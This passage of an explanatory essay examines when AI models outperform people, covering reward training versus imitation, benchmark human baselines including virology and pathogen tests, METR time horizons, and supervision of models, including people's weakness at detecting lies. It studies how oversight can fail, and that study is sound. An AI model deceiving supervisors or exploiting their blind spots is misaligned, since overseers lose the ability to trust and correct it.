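Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a maths problem and two are right. A common version of the method gives 1 to each right attempt and 0 to each wrong one, subtracts the group's average (0.25) and divides by its standard deviation (0.43). Each right attempt then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and the update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting any of the eight right, so there would rarely be a success to reinforce.

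Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Write π₀(*y*) for the starting probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) for its reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of training is then

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

With rewards of 1 and 0, this multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2.

| Probability of a right answer before | Probability after |
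|---|---|
| 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 6,700 |
| 0 | 0 |

The formula does not depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. In the earlier five-option example with a shared mistake, an imitator at temperature 0 was always wrong. Reward training would raise the probability of the right answer from 40 to 99 per cent, just as it would if the errors were scattered. Reward training can therefore remove mistakes that most people share, as long as somebody can check the answers.

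Reward can also help a learner outperform a poor demonstrator in tasks that don't involve language. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes an agent that copies a demonstrator and also collects its own rewards. The agent continually compares its results with the demonstrator's, and relies on its own experience when the demonstrator's results are no better.

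Mathematics and code suit this training because a program can check a numerical answer against a key, or run code against tests, millions of times at little cost. Their suitability doesn't depend on how well people do these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

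Checking work is easy only once someone has specified exactly what counts as success. In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, Kruer (2026) calls pure mathematics the best case for AI because the statement of a theorem is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have examined for decades. Lean, the program that checks the proofs, was built to resist the kinds of errors a model could exploit. In most other fields, an expert would have to write the specification first, and Kruer thinks this can take far more effort than doing the work. He says a typical processor project has about three engineers working on specification and testing for every one on design.

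### Two orderings

If imitation decides what comes first, models should exceed humans early on subjects that are well covered in text and where human errors are large and scattered. If reward training decides, they should exceed humans early on tasks whose answers are easy to check, whether or not people are good at them. The two predictions are often the same.

| | Answers cheap to check | Answers slow, costly or disputed |
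|---|---|---|
| People do badly | Both predict early overshoot (proving hard theorems, speeding up code) | Only imitation predicts it (pricing insurance consistently) |
| People do well | Only reward training predicts it (simple visual puzzles) | Neither predicts it (everyday housework) |

A result on hard theorems or on housework can't favour one ordering over the other, however striking it is.

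This limits what we can learn from the mathematical results of 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that, in November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis helped to unsettle many people in the AI industry. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859, and AI was central to its proof. Kruer's post followed another AI result, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. These results are much stronger cases of exceeding people than any test score, because nobody had achieved either one before.

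The models can't have produced these proofs just by removing scattered errors, because a vote among mathematicians could not have produced a proof that none of them had. Imitation may still have contributed by supplying methods from papers that no one person had read. The proofs fit the headroom hypothesis as well as they fit reward training, since formal reasoning is hard for people and easy to check.

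A checker is also useful after training has finished. A model that finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one in 5,000, and Lean can be used to identify it. A model that named the right disease equally rarely would be useless, because doctors couldn't tell which answer was right.

### Where judgement lags

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked at both kinds of task in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). On coding and optimization, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people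 at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models may not stay weak at designing evaluations. METR placed newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, adds that there are few judgement tasks, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

METR's contrast is what one would expect from reward training, but it isn't good evidence against the other ordering. Any score for a philosophical argument ultimately comes from people, and METR's researchers decided which evaluations were useful to METR. As with reading comprehension, relying on human judgment leaves an imitator little room to pull ahead.

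*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes the same divide in research, a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and his colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This is a harder test than METR's, because an agent has to choose the question as well as answer it. But most human researchers' first attempts at a paper would probably fail too, and the rejections alone don't show how far behind the agents were.

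Evidence from ordinary work points the same way. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original, easier-to-verify tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons, the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons he extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Ease of checking can't account for all of this gap, because real tasks also come with vague instructions and depend on knowledge of the company's own systems. A model might struggle with those even if a program could mark the result.

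### Tasks on which the orderings disagree

Tasks that people do well and a program can mark are more telling. In the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one, and a program can mark the answer by comparing two grids. Margondai and colleagues report that 62 per cent of 13,405 human attempts succeeded, in a median time of 2.2 minutes, while leading models scored under 5 per cent when the puzzles came out in 2025. That same year, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42 on problems that hardly anyone can solve.

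Models solved the puzzles later than the olympiad problems, as the imitation ordering predicts for something people are good at. If easy checking were enough for early success, models should have solved the puzzles at least as early. But the puzzles' designers deliberately chose ones that models found hard, which weakens the comparison. Training text also contains a great deal of worked mathematics and very little about coloured grids, and that difference could explain the delay regardless of human skill.

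By contrast, models passed people at some tasks before anyone had rewarded them for it. GPT-3 beat untrained people at recall, and base models beat people at predicting neuroscience results, where they also did better than versions with further training. A program could have graded both tests, but nobody had used the answer keys in training, so the ease of checking answers can't have caused the models' lead.

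Checkability alone therefore predicts some of the order incorrectly. But it explains better than imitation does why models have gone so far in mathematics and code, where they have passed even the best people.

### Whether reward training adds ability or draws it out

Crediting reward training for those leads assumes that it gave the models something the base models lacked. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model can become more likely to succeed on the first try but less likely to succeed at least once in many tries, as an invented pair of problems shows.

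| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average with 1 try | Average with 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | over 99% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared reward-trained models with their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Across several model families, the reward-trained models did better when given few tries, but the base models did better when given many. The base models would also sometimes have written the same solutions as the trained models. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limits of the trained one. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger model, did add new ways of reasoning. Imitation was therefore the stage that extended what a model could do, although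 the model was imitating another model rather than a human.

Verma got a similar result from an experiment on Qwen3-14B that cost about three dollars. Reward training raised the model's score on a single try by 2.1 percentage points, but the base model scored higher when both had 64 tries. He concludes that this kind of training "sharpens" a model's abilities and does not expand them, but one model and one set of problems are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

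Scores that allow many tries can overstate a base model's ability. Every answer on AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. Luck could therefore explain some of the base models' lead when models get many tries, but not why base models also assign a reasonable probability to the trained models' full solutions.

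Later work found real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 tries. Some became solvable during training, including some from a test not used in training, but as training continued, the model became unable to solve a growing number of other problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and proposes keeping the model's probabilities on those problems close to their original values.

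*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a reason for the conflicting results. Developers often train a model on written solutions and then reward it for solving the same questions, which leaves it little to discover. In the paper, reward training applied directly to a model that had learned only from general text raised its score, both with one try per question and with 32.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right 60 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, and has about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in 256 tries. If reward training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the long problem 36 per cent of the time. The model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new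 kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training works in roughly this way, and counts the resulting solutions as new abilities.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on the state of the base model. In the first of three cases, the base model already produces whole solutions sometimes, and reward training makes them more frequent. In the second, it can do every step but can't put them together. In the third, it lacks some of the steps. Qu tested this scheme only on artificial tasks with three small models, but it fits the formula above, in which an answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows theoretically that, in the worst case, the number of scored attempts needed to improve much on the base model grows exponentially.

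Even when the base model could already produce the solutions, reward training may do more than lowering the temperature would. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) let a base model write its own solutions to AIME problems but replaced its choice of token wherever the trained model's top choice differed from its own. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reward training. Karan and Du had succeeded with sampling that favours the base model's most likely complete answers, but here that method did not reliably recover the gain. On one problem, the base model overlooked an overlap between two groups of solutions, and a few substituted tokens led it to check for one. People often do such checks on scratch paper and leave them out of their written solutions, so a model trained to imitate those solutions may know how to make the checks but seldom do so unprompted.

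If this is right, the two orderings describe different stages of the same process. Imitation determines which solutions a model can reach, and reward training makes the model produce some of them reliably, where a checker can recognize them. In long multiplication, for example, a calculator can check every answer, but if a base model almost never gets one right, there is almost nothing to reward until the model learns to write out the steps.

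### What further training did to calibration

Later training can also undo some of what a model learned by imitation, as when GPT-4 became less well calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes worse calibration as a general pattern in models trained on instructions and human ratings, even when their accuracy improves. Conversation also contributes, since models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. Training on human ratings can also lead a model to adjust its confidence to suit the user's beliefs.

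Tests that reward guessing are another cause. If a right answer added a point, a wrong one subtracted a point and a blank scored zero, guessing would raise the expected score only when the answer was more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

A program could easily reward good calibration by asking for a probability with each answer and using the Brier score, which is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. People are also overconfident, so both orderings would put calibration among the tasks on which models should surpass people early. Models hadn't done so, which suggests that both orderings also need to account for whether developers choose to reward a skill. Most developers measured accuracy instead of calibration.

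### An experiment to separate the orderings

A cleaner test would compare the base version of a model with further-trained versions of the same model, on tasks where researchers have already measured how badly people do and how scattered their errors are. Half the tasks would have answers that are easy to check. Researchers would apply reward training to some tasks but not to comparable ones, to see whether the model outperforms people only where a checker was used.

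Researchers would also cap the skill of the people whose work the model learns from, because otherwise a model that beats typical people may just be copying better ones. Chess, programming contests and forecasting tournaments rate their participants, so researchers could leave out everyone above a chosen level and then see which version of the model exceeds that level.

| Result | What it would support |
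|---|---|
| The base version beats its best authors where errors are scattered, including on tasks that are hard to check | Imitation decides the order |
| The base version stays at or below its authors' level, and only versions rewarded on a task pass them | Reward training decides the order |
| The base version succeeds only in many tries, and rewarded versions succeed on the first | Imitation sets what is possible, and reward training decides which of it appears |

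To test the base version fairly, researchers would show it worked examples first, because it doesn't reliably answer questions. They would also try several sampling temperatures and take votes among its answers. Otherwise, they could mistake an improvement in how a model presents its knowledge for an improvement in ability.

Capping the skill in a model's training data is easy in chess, where a model can learn from games alone. It is hard in language, because even if all the contest entries a model sees come from mediocre programmers, it will still have read textbooks by excellent ones. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a programming language and having only people of known skill write code in it, though results from such a small, artificial setting may not hold for ordinary text. Parts of this experiment have already been done. Zhang and colleagues capped the skill of their chess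 players but used no reward training. Itzhak and colleagues compared base models with further-trained ones, but the further training was itself imitation. The easiest next step would be to add reward training to the capped chess models. This would show how much reward training can improve a model that learned only from players rated 1500 or below. But chess results can be checked perfectly, so the harder half of the test would still need tasks that only people can mark.

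## What a human baseline shows where people do badly

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test. Evaluators use people's scores as a threshold for models to pass, their answers as the answer key, and the time they need for a task as a measure of its difficulty. These uses work reasonably well when people are good at the task, but less well where people do badly, which is also where models are likely to overtake people early.

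### Passing a low bar

Experts scored 65 per cent on GPQA, the graduate-level science test described earlier, or 74 per cent leaving out their slips, which are mostly scattered errors. A model that had the experts' knowledge but made no slips would therefore beat the lower baseline by nine points. A model that scored 70 per cent would be above the lower baseline but below the higher one.

Neither figure stayed a useful target for long. Margondai and colleagues list a score of 87.7 for OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, about a year after the test came out. They also cite an audit that found most questions in the test's "Diamond" subset valid, so errors in the answer key probably don't explain much of the experts' low score.

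The human baseline is lower still on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, an organisation working on pandemic prevention, built to measure practical laboratory knowledge. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists wrote questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them. SecureBio dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322. Virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, even though they answered only questions in fields they had named as their own.

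| Model | Score | Share of virologists it outscored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | 100% |

The last row comes from an April 2026 assessment by SecureBio. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test but missed almost half of the questions, so a later model could score much higher without raising the figure in the last column.

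The virologists may know more than their low score suggests. In the format SecureBio recommends, a question has several correct options and the answer has to include all of them. Suppose a question lists seven statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the expert gets all seven right 21 per cent of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 89 per cent of the time gets all seven right 44 per cent of the time. All-or-nothing marking can therefore turn a modest advantage on each statement into about double the score, and these two results are close to what the virologists and o3 scored.

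Developers use results like these to judge whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that the experts' score can serve as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. Exceeding it does not establish that the risk is real. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* argues that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little danger, but a high score is very ambiguous. It gives the virology test more weight than most because the questions are hard and cover know-how that people usually pick up in the laboratory.

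A threshold of this kind is useful only while models score below it, and they soon pass a low threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. From then on, the comparison could no longer rule out risk from the leading models, but it didn't show that they were dangerous. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* still called it an open question how test scores translate into real-world risk.

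By November 2026, comparisons with human experts no longer distinguished one model from another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on another SecureBio test, which covers work with human pathogens. All 13 exceeded the expert reference of 31 per cent, with scores from 48.3 to 61, and the top five were within one point of each other. Beam came first, 30 points above the reference. Its lead over the median expert was larger by an unknown amount, because SecureBio had reported only that the median expert scored below 31 per cent.

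A model can also score below the human baseline because it refuses to answer. In SecureBio's April assessment, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the questions on the pathogen test, but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. The questions it answered may have been easier, so its score is not a reliable measure of what it knows, whether or not refusals are counted. Three SecureBio biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with GPT-5.5 and judged its scientific reasoning strong. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something harmful remained a critical concern.

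### Which people, under what conditions

The human baseline also depends on how testers measure people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 960 questions about pictures from ten existing tests and reduced each to two answer options, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They varied how long people saw the picture and whether they read the question first.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
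|---|---|
| The picture for 0.08 seconds, then the question | 66.9% |
| The question, then the picture for 0.08 seconds | 68.7% |
| The picture for as long as they liked, then the question | 75.8% |
| The question, then the picture for as long as they liked | 81.0% |

Of 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people in the first row and 6 beat those in the last. A developer could therefore describe the seven models that beat the first group but not the last as better or worse than humans, depending on which group it chose.

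Even the scores in the last row understate what people can do. On V\*, a test about small details in large pictures, people in that condition scored 60.6 per cent, while the published human score is almost 99. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details were too small to make out because participants could not zoom in. If so, the people lacked information that was in the picture file, and their low score is not evidence of headroom. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people read the question first and take their time, and letting them zoom in when a test depends on detail.

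Most published tests don't include enough information for readers to spot such problems. Kang and colleagues examined the reports that introduced 101 tests of this kind. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful without reporting these details.

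*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge. Under the standard, developers should describe who took part in the human baseline, how testers recruited them and drew out their best performance, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. Developers should also state what result would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could describe a poor baseline fully and still meet it.

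Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not what its scores meant. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three.

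The virology comparison is uneven because the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one. The easier format can also hide differences between models. In OpenAI's report on o3, which used a version with one correct option, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. In SecureBio's recommended format, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

### When people write the answer key

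If a report gives the human score, readers can see when that score is easy to beat. Mistakes in the answer key are harder to notice, because a good model loses points when its correct answers don't match the key.

Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and testers use one person's answers as the key. If people's errors are independent, a second person agrees with the key when both are right (64 per cent of the time) and when both are wrong (4 per cent), and so scores 68 per cent. A perfect model scores 80, because it disagrees with the key wherever the key is wrong. In general, a model that is right with probability *a* has an expected score of

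score = *k* · *a* + (1 − *k*) · (1 − *a*)

where *k* is the accuracy of the key. When *k* is 0.8, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.6 points to the score. The perfect model still comes out ahead of people, but by 12 points instead of 20.

Suppose instead that everybody gives the same wrong answer to 20 per cent of the questions and the right answer to the rest. People are still right 80 per cent of the time, but they now agree with the key on every question and score 100 per cent, while the perfect model again scores 80 per cent.

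| People's errors | Whose answers form the key | A person's score | A perfect model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One person's | 68% | 80% |
| Scattered | The majority of five people | 77% | 94% |
| Shared | One person's, or any majority | 100% | 80% |

Asking more people makes the key more accurate when their errors are scattered, but not when they share the same errors. In the last row, a model that always gives people's most common answer also scores 100 per cent. A developer choosing by score would pick that model over the perfect one, and training the perfect model with rewards based on the same key would teach it to make people's mistakes.

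Testers often check a key by measuring how often people agree. This works well in the scattered case, where two people agree 68 per cent of the time. Solving *k*² + (1 − *k*)² = 0.68 gives an accuracy of 80 per cent (the other solution, 20 per cent, would mean people do worse than chance), and testers could then use the earlier formula to correct a model's score. In the shared case people always agree, so the same calculation wrongly gives 100 per cent. High agreement is therefore good evidence of a reliable key only if testers have some other reason to think people don't share mistakes.

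Real answer keys usually fall between these extremes. On the virology test, the right answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus, and that models are surprisingly good at it. It attributes the models' lead to a "wisdom of the crowd" in their training text. The averaging view predicts this result. But a model that had learned a mistake common among virologists would also gain points if the reviewers shared that mistake.

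SecureBio also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and took this as a reason to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick". Testers could start by asking new experts to check such questions. Models also share mistakes, so their agreement is a reason to recheck the key, but not to change it.

### Human working time as a unit

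The nonprofit METR uses people to measure how long tasks are, and mostly uses a program to score the attempts. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people succeed in 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the length is 40 minutes.

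Models then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β · log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 50 per cent. At that value the left side of the equation is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

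A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It completes about 77 per cent of 16-minute tasks and 23 per cent of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80 per cent horizon is only 13 minutes, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that horizons at 80 per cent are roughly a fifth as long as those at 50 per cent. All these times are how long the tasks take people, and the model might finish in seconds.

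A task can take people a long time because it involves a lot of work or because people are slow at that kind of work, and measuring tasks by human completion time doesn't separate the two. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a person weeks, so a simple program tested on such problems would have a time horizon of weeks. METR's tasks are much closer to what professionals do every day, but they must also include some steps at which people are slow. If models overtake people first at those steps, the models' time horizons will partly measure how slow people are.

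People also differ widely in how long they take to do the same work. When METR tested people on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model's horizon would therefore be much longer if measured in contractor hours than in staff hours. METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the people it timed, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a quarter.

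Failed attempts are a bigger problem. On the longer tasks in the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR leaves the failures out of its times because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but some presumably failed because the task was hard. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours each, and two others give up but would have needed 16 hours each. METR would record four hours, while the geometric mean for all four people would be eight hours.

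*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler from late November 2026, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread in people's speed would lengthen or shorten horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time of the best horizon changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

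The doubling time is more stable because it depends on ratios. If every human time is too short by the same factor, horizons of one and two hours may really be two and four hours, but the second is still double the first. But an error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are. Testing this requires data that METR had not published.

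*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, October 2026) reanalyzes METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for models. Tasks that took people longer were harder for models overall, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

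Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't use human time. When they stretched and shifted that scale to fit METR's chart, the estimates were almost identical to the horizons they had calculated with a method close to METR's. So the chart may be a good record of how able models are, though its hours and minutes are less trustworthy. Lewis drew the same distinction between ranking abilities and measuring the distance between them. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute METR's main finding that horizons have grown exponentially.

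Human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. For 29 per cent of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measured time and used an expert's estimate. In January 2026, METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She attributed the wide interval to the small number of long tasks, the use of estimated times and the models' ability to do nearly all the tasks in the test.

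Small choices in the analysis then start to matter. In early 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set. Timing people on tasks this long is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

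The human failures could instead become part of the measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring models by the longest tasks on which they are more reliable than the people METR tested. This measure doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's over the same period. It is fairer because it doesn't hold models to a standard of reliability that people don't meet. But it counts all the human failures, and if many of them had nothing to do with the task, people are more reliable than the data suggest and models passed them later than this measure implies.

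### Measuring without a human score

On some tasks, later outcomes can replace people's answers. A forecast turns out to be right or wrong, and an insurer learns what its customers claim. Outcomes don't contain the mistakes people share, but they can take years to learn, and some are never known. In bail cases, for example, nobody learns how a defendant would have behaved if the judge had decided differently.

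To test whether a model could help someone make a weapon, evaluators can run trials on harmless laboratory work in which only some people have a model's help. SecureBio has said that it and others would run such trials. A trial measures how much the model helps, whether or not it outscores experts on a written test. But trials are slow, and developers may release better models before one finishes.

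Formal proof needs no human baseline, no matter how badly people do at finding proofs. But it does need the kind of exact specification that Kruer described, and that rules out using it for most medical, legal and commercial decisions.

In a consistency check, testers ask a model related questions and look for answers that can't all be right, so they need neither a known outcome nor an expert. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70 per cent chance of passing and, when asked separately, a 40 per cent chance of failing. The squared errors of the two forecasts add up to 0.25 if the bill passes and 0.85 if it fails. Changing the forecasts to 65 and 35 per cent lowers the totals to 0.245 and 0.845. Testers could therefore know before the vote that the model's forecasts could be improved, whatever happened to the bill.

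Such checks also catch some shared errors. If a model says the ball costs 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem, we can ask it for the price of the bat. If it answers $1, the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball, but the problem says the difference is $1. The checks only test whether a model's answers are consistent, so a model could pass every one while repeating a common health myth that contradicts nothing else it believes.

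Testers can also strengthen the human baseline by pooling several people's answers or giving them tools and more time. Pooling and reference materials both raised doctors' scores in the diagnosis studies described earlier. A model that beats a well-equipped team has done more than avoid slips or remember more than one person can. However, pooling doesn't remove errors that people share, and it costs several times as much. It is also of little use on a test like SecureBio's, where the answer key is what several experts agreed on, because a large enough team of similar experts would reproduce the key.

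The cheapest option is to compare models only with each other. Statistical methods like those Nguyen and Fithian used can estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures, even if no person has attempted the questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, takes a similar approach. Nguyen and Fithian note that it can draw on far more tests because it isn't tied to human time, but that its scores are harder to interpret. Readers of the Gemini report had the same difficulty when it compared Gemini only with older versions of itself. Models also tend to fail on the same questions, so when they all make a mistake, the question may simply look hard.

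## Supervising a model with skills that people lack

A person supervising a model has to decide whether to accept each answer. That can require telling whether a statement is honest, finding mistakes in long or technical work, and judging even a very persuasive argument on its merits. People do all three badly when supervising under typical conditions. If models overtake people early where people are weak, they may surpass their supervisors at these skills without the supervisors noticing. Those models could also help people check work, even while people remain better at many other things.

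### Telling lies from truth

*Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged, without training or aids, whether statements were true or lies. These people were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) combined 108 studies and found that police officers, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. People's confidence wasn't significantly related to their accuracy either.

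A model may have less room to improve on this score than its closeness to chance suggests. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) analysed such judgements with the lens model, used earlier to separate the sources of error in the psychologists' ratings. It found that people rarely rely on the wrong cues and do badly mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. A model that saw only the same behaviour would face the same limit.

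The wording of a statement seems to be better evidence of deception. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 years of research on programs that classify statements from their text, and estimated an average accuracy of 74 per cent. People who score transcripts by hand against a list of cues reach about 70 per cent.

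Even 74 per cent may be too high. Only 12 per cent of the reports used statements whose truth researchers could fully verify, and accuracy fell by about 5 points when researchers tested a program on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. The most reused dataset took its honest hotel reviews from TripAdvisor and its fake ones from paid workers, so a program could do well by telling the two sources apart.

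Most of those programs learned from statements already labelled true or false. Language models simply asked whether a statement is honest have done no better than people. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) collected 39,200 judgements from four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 54.6 per cent were right. Depending on which theory of deception the prompt included, the models answered "truthful" between 32 and 88 per cent of the time, but their accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 per cent. None of the four was among the leading models by late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

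So people are bad at detecting lies, and these models were no better at it. A likely reason is that ordinary text contains many lies, but few of them are labeled as lies.

People can also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged statements after seeing the verdicts of a fictitious AI system. One group saw verdicts that were right 89 per cent of the time. The more confident a verdict was, the further people departed from it, especially if it was an accusation. Their input either lowered the system's accuracy or had no effect on it. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a program was right 69 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance once people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

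Some reluctance to accuse makes sense when lies are rare, because most accusations can be false, just as most positive results were in the earlier disease example. If 1 statement in 100 is a lie, a program that correctly identifies 74 per cent of lies and 74 per cent of truths will be right in only about 3 of every 100 accusations. These studies also concern lies told by people, and a model's false statements may show different signs or none.

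### Finding mistakes in long or technical work

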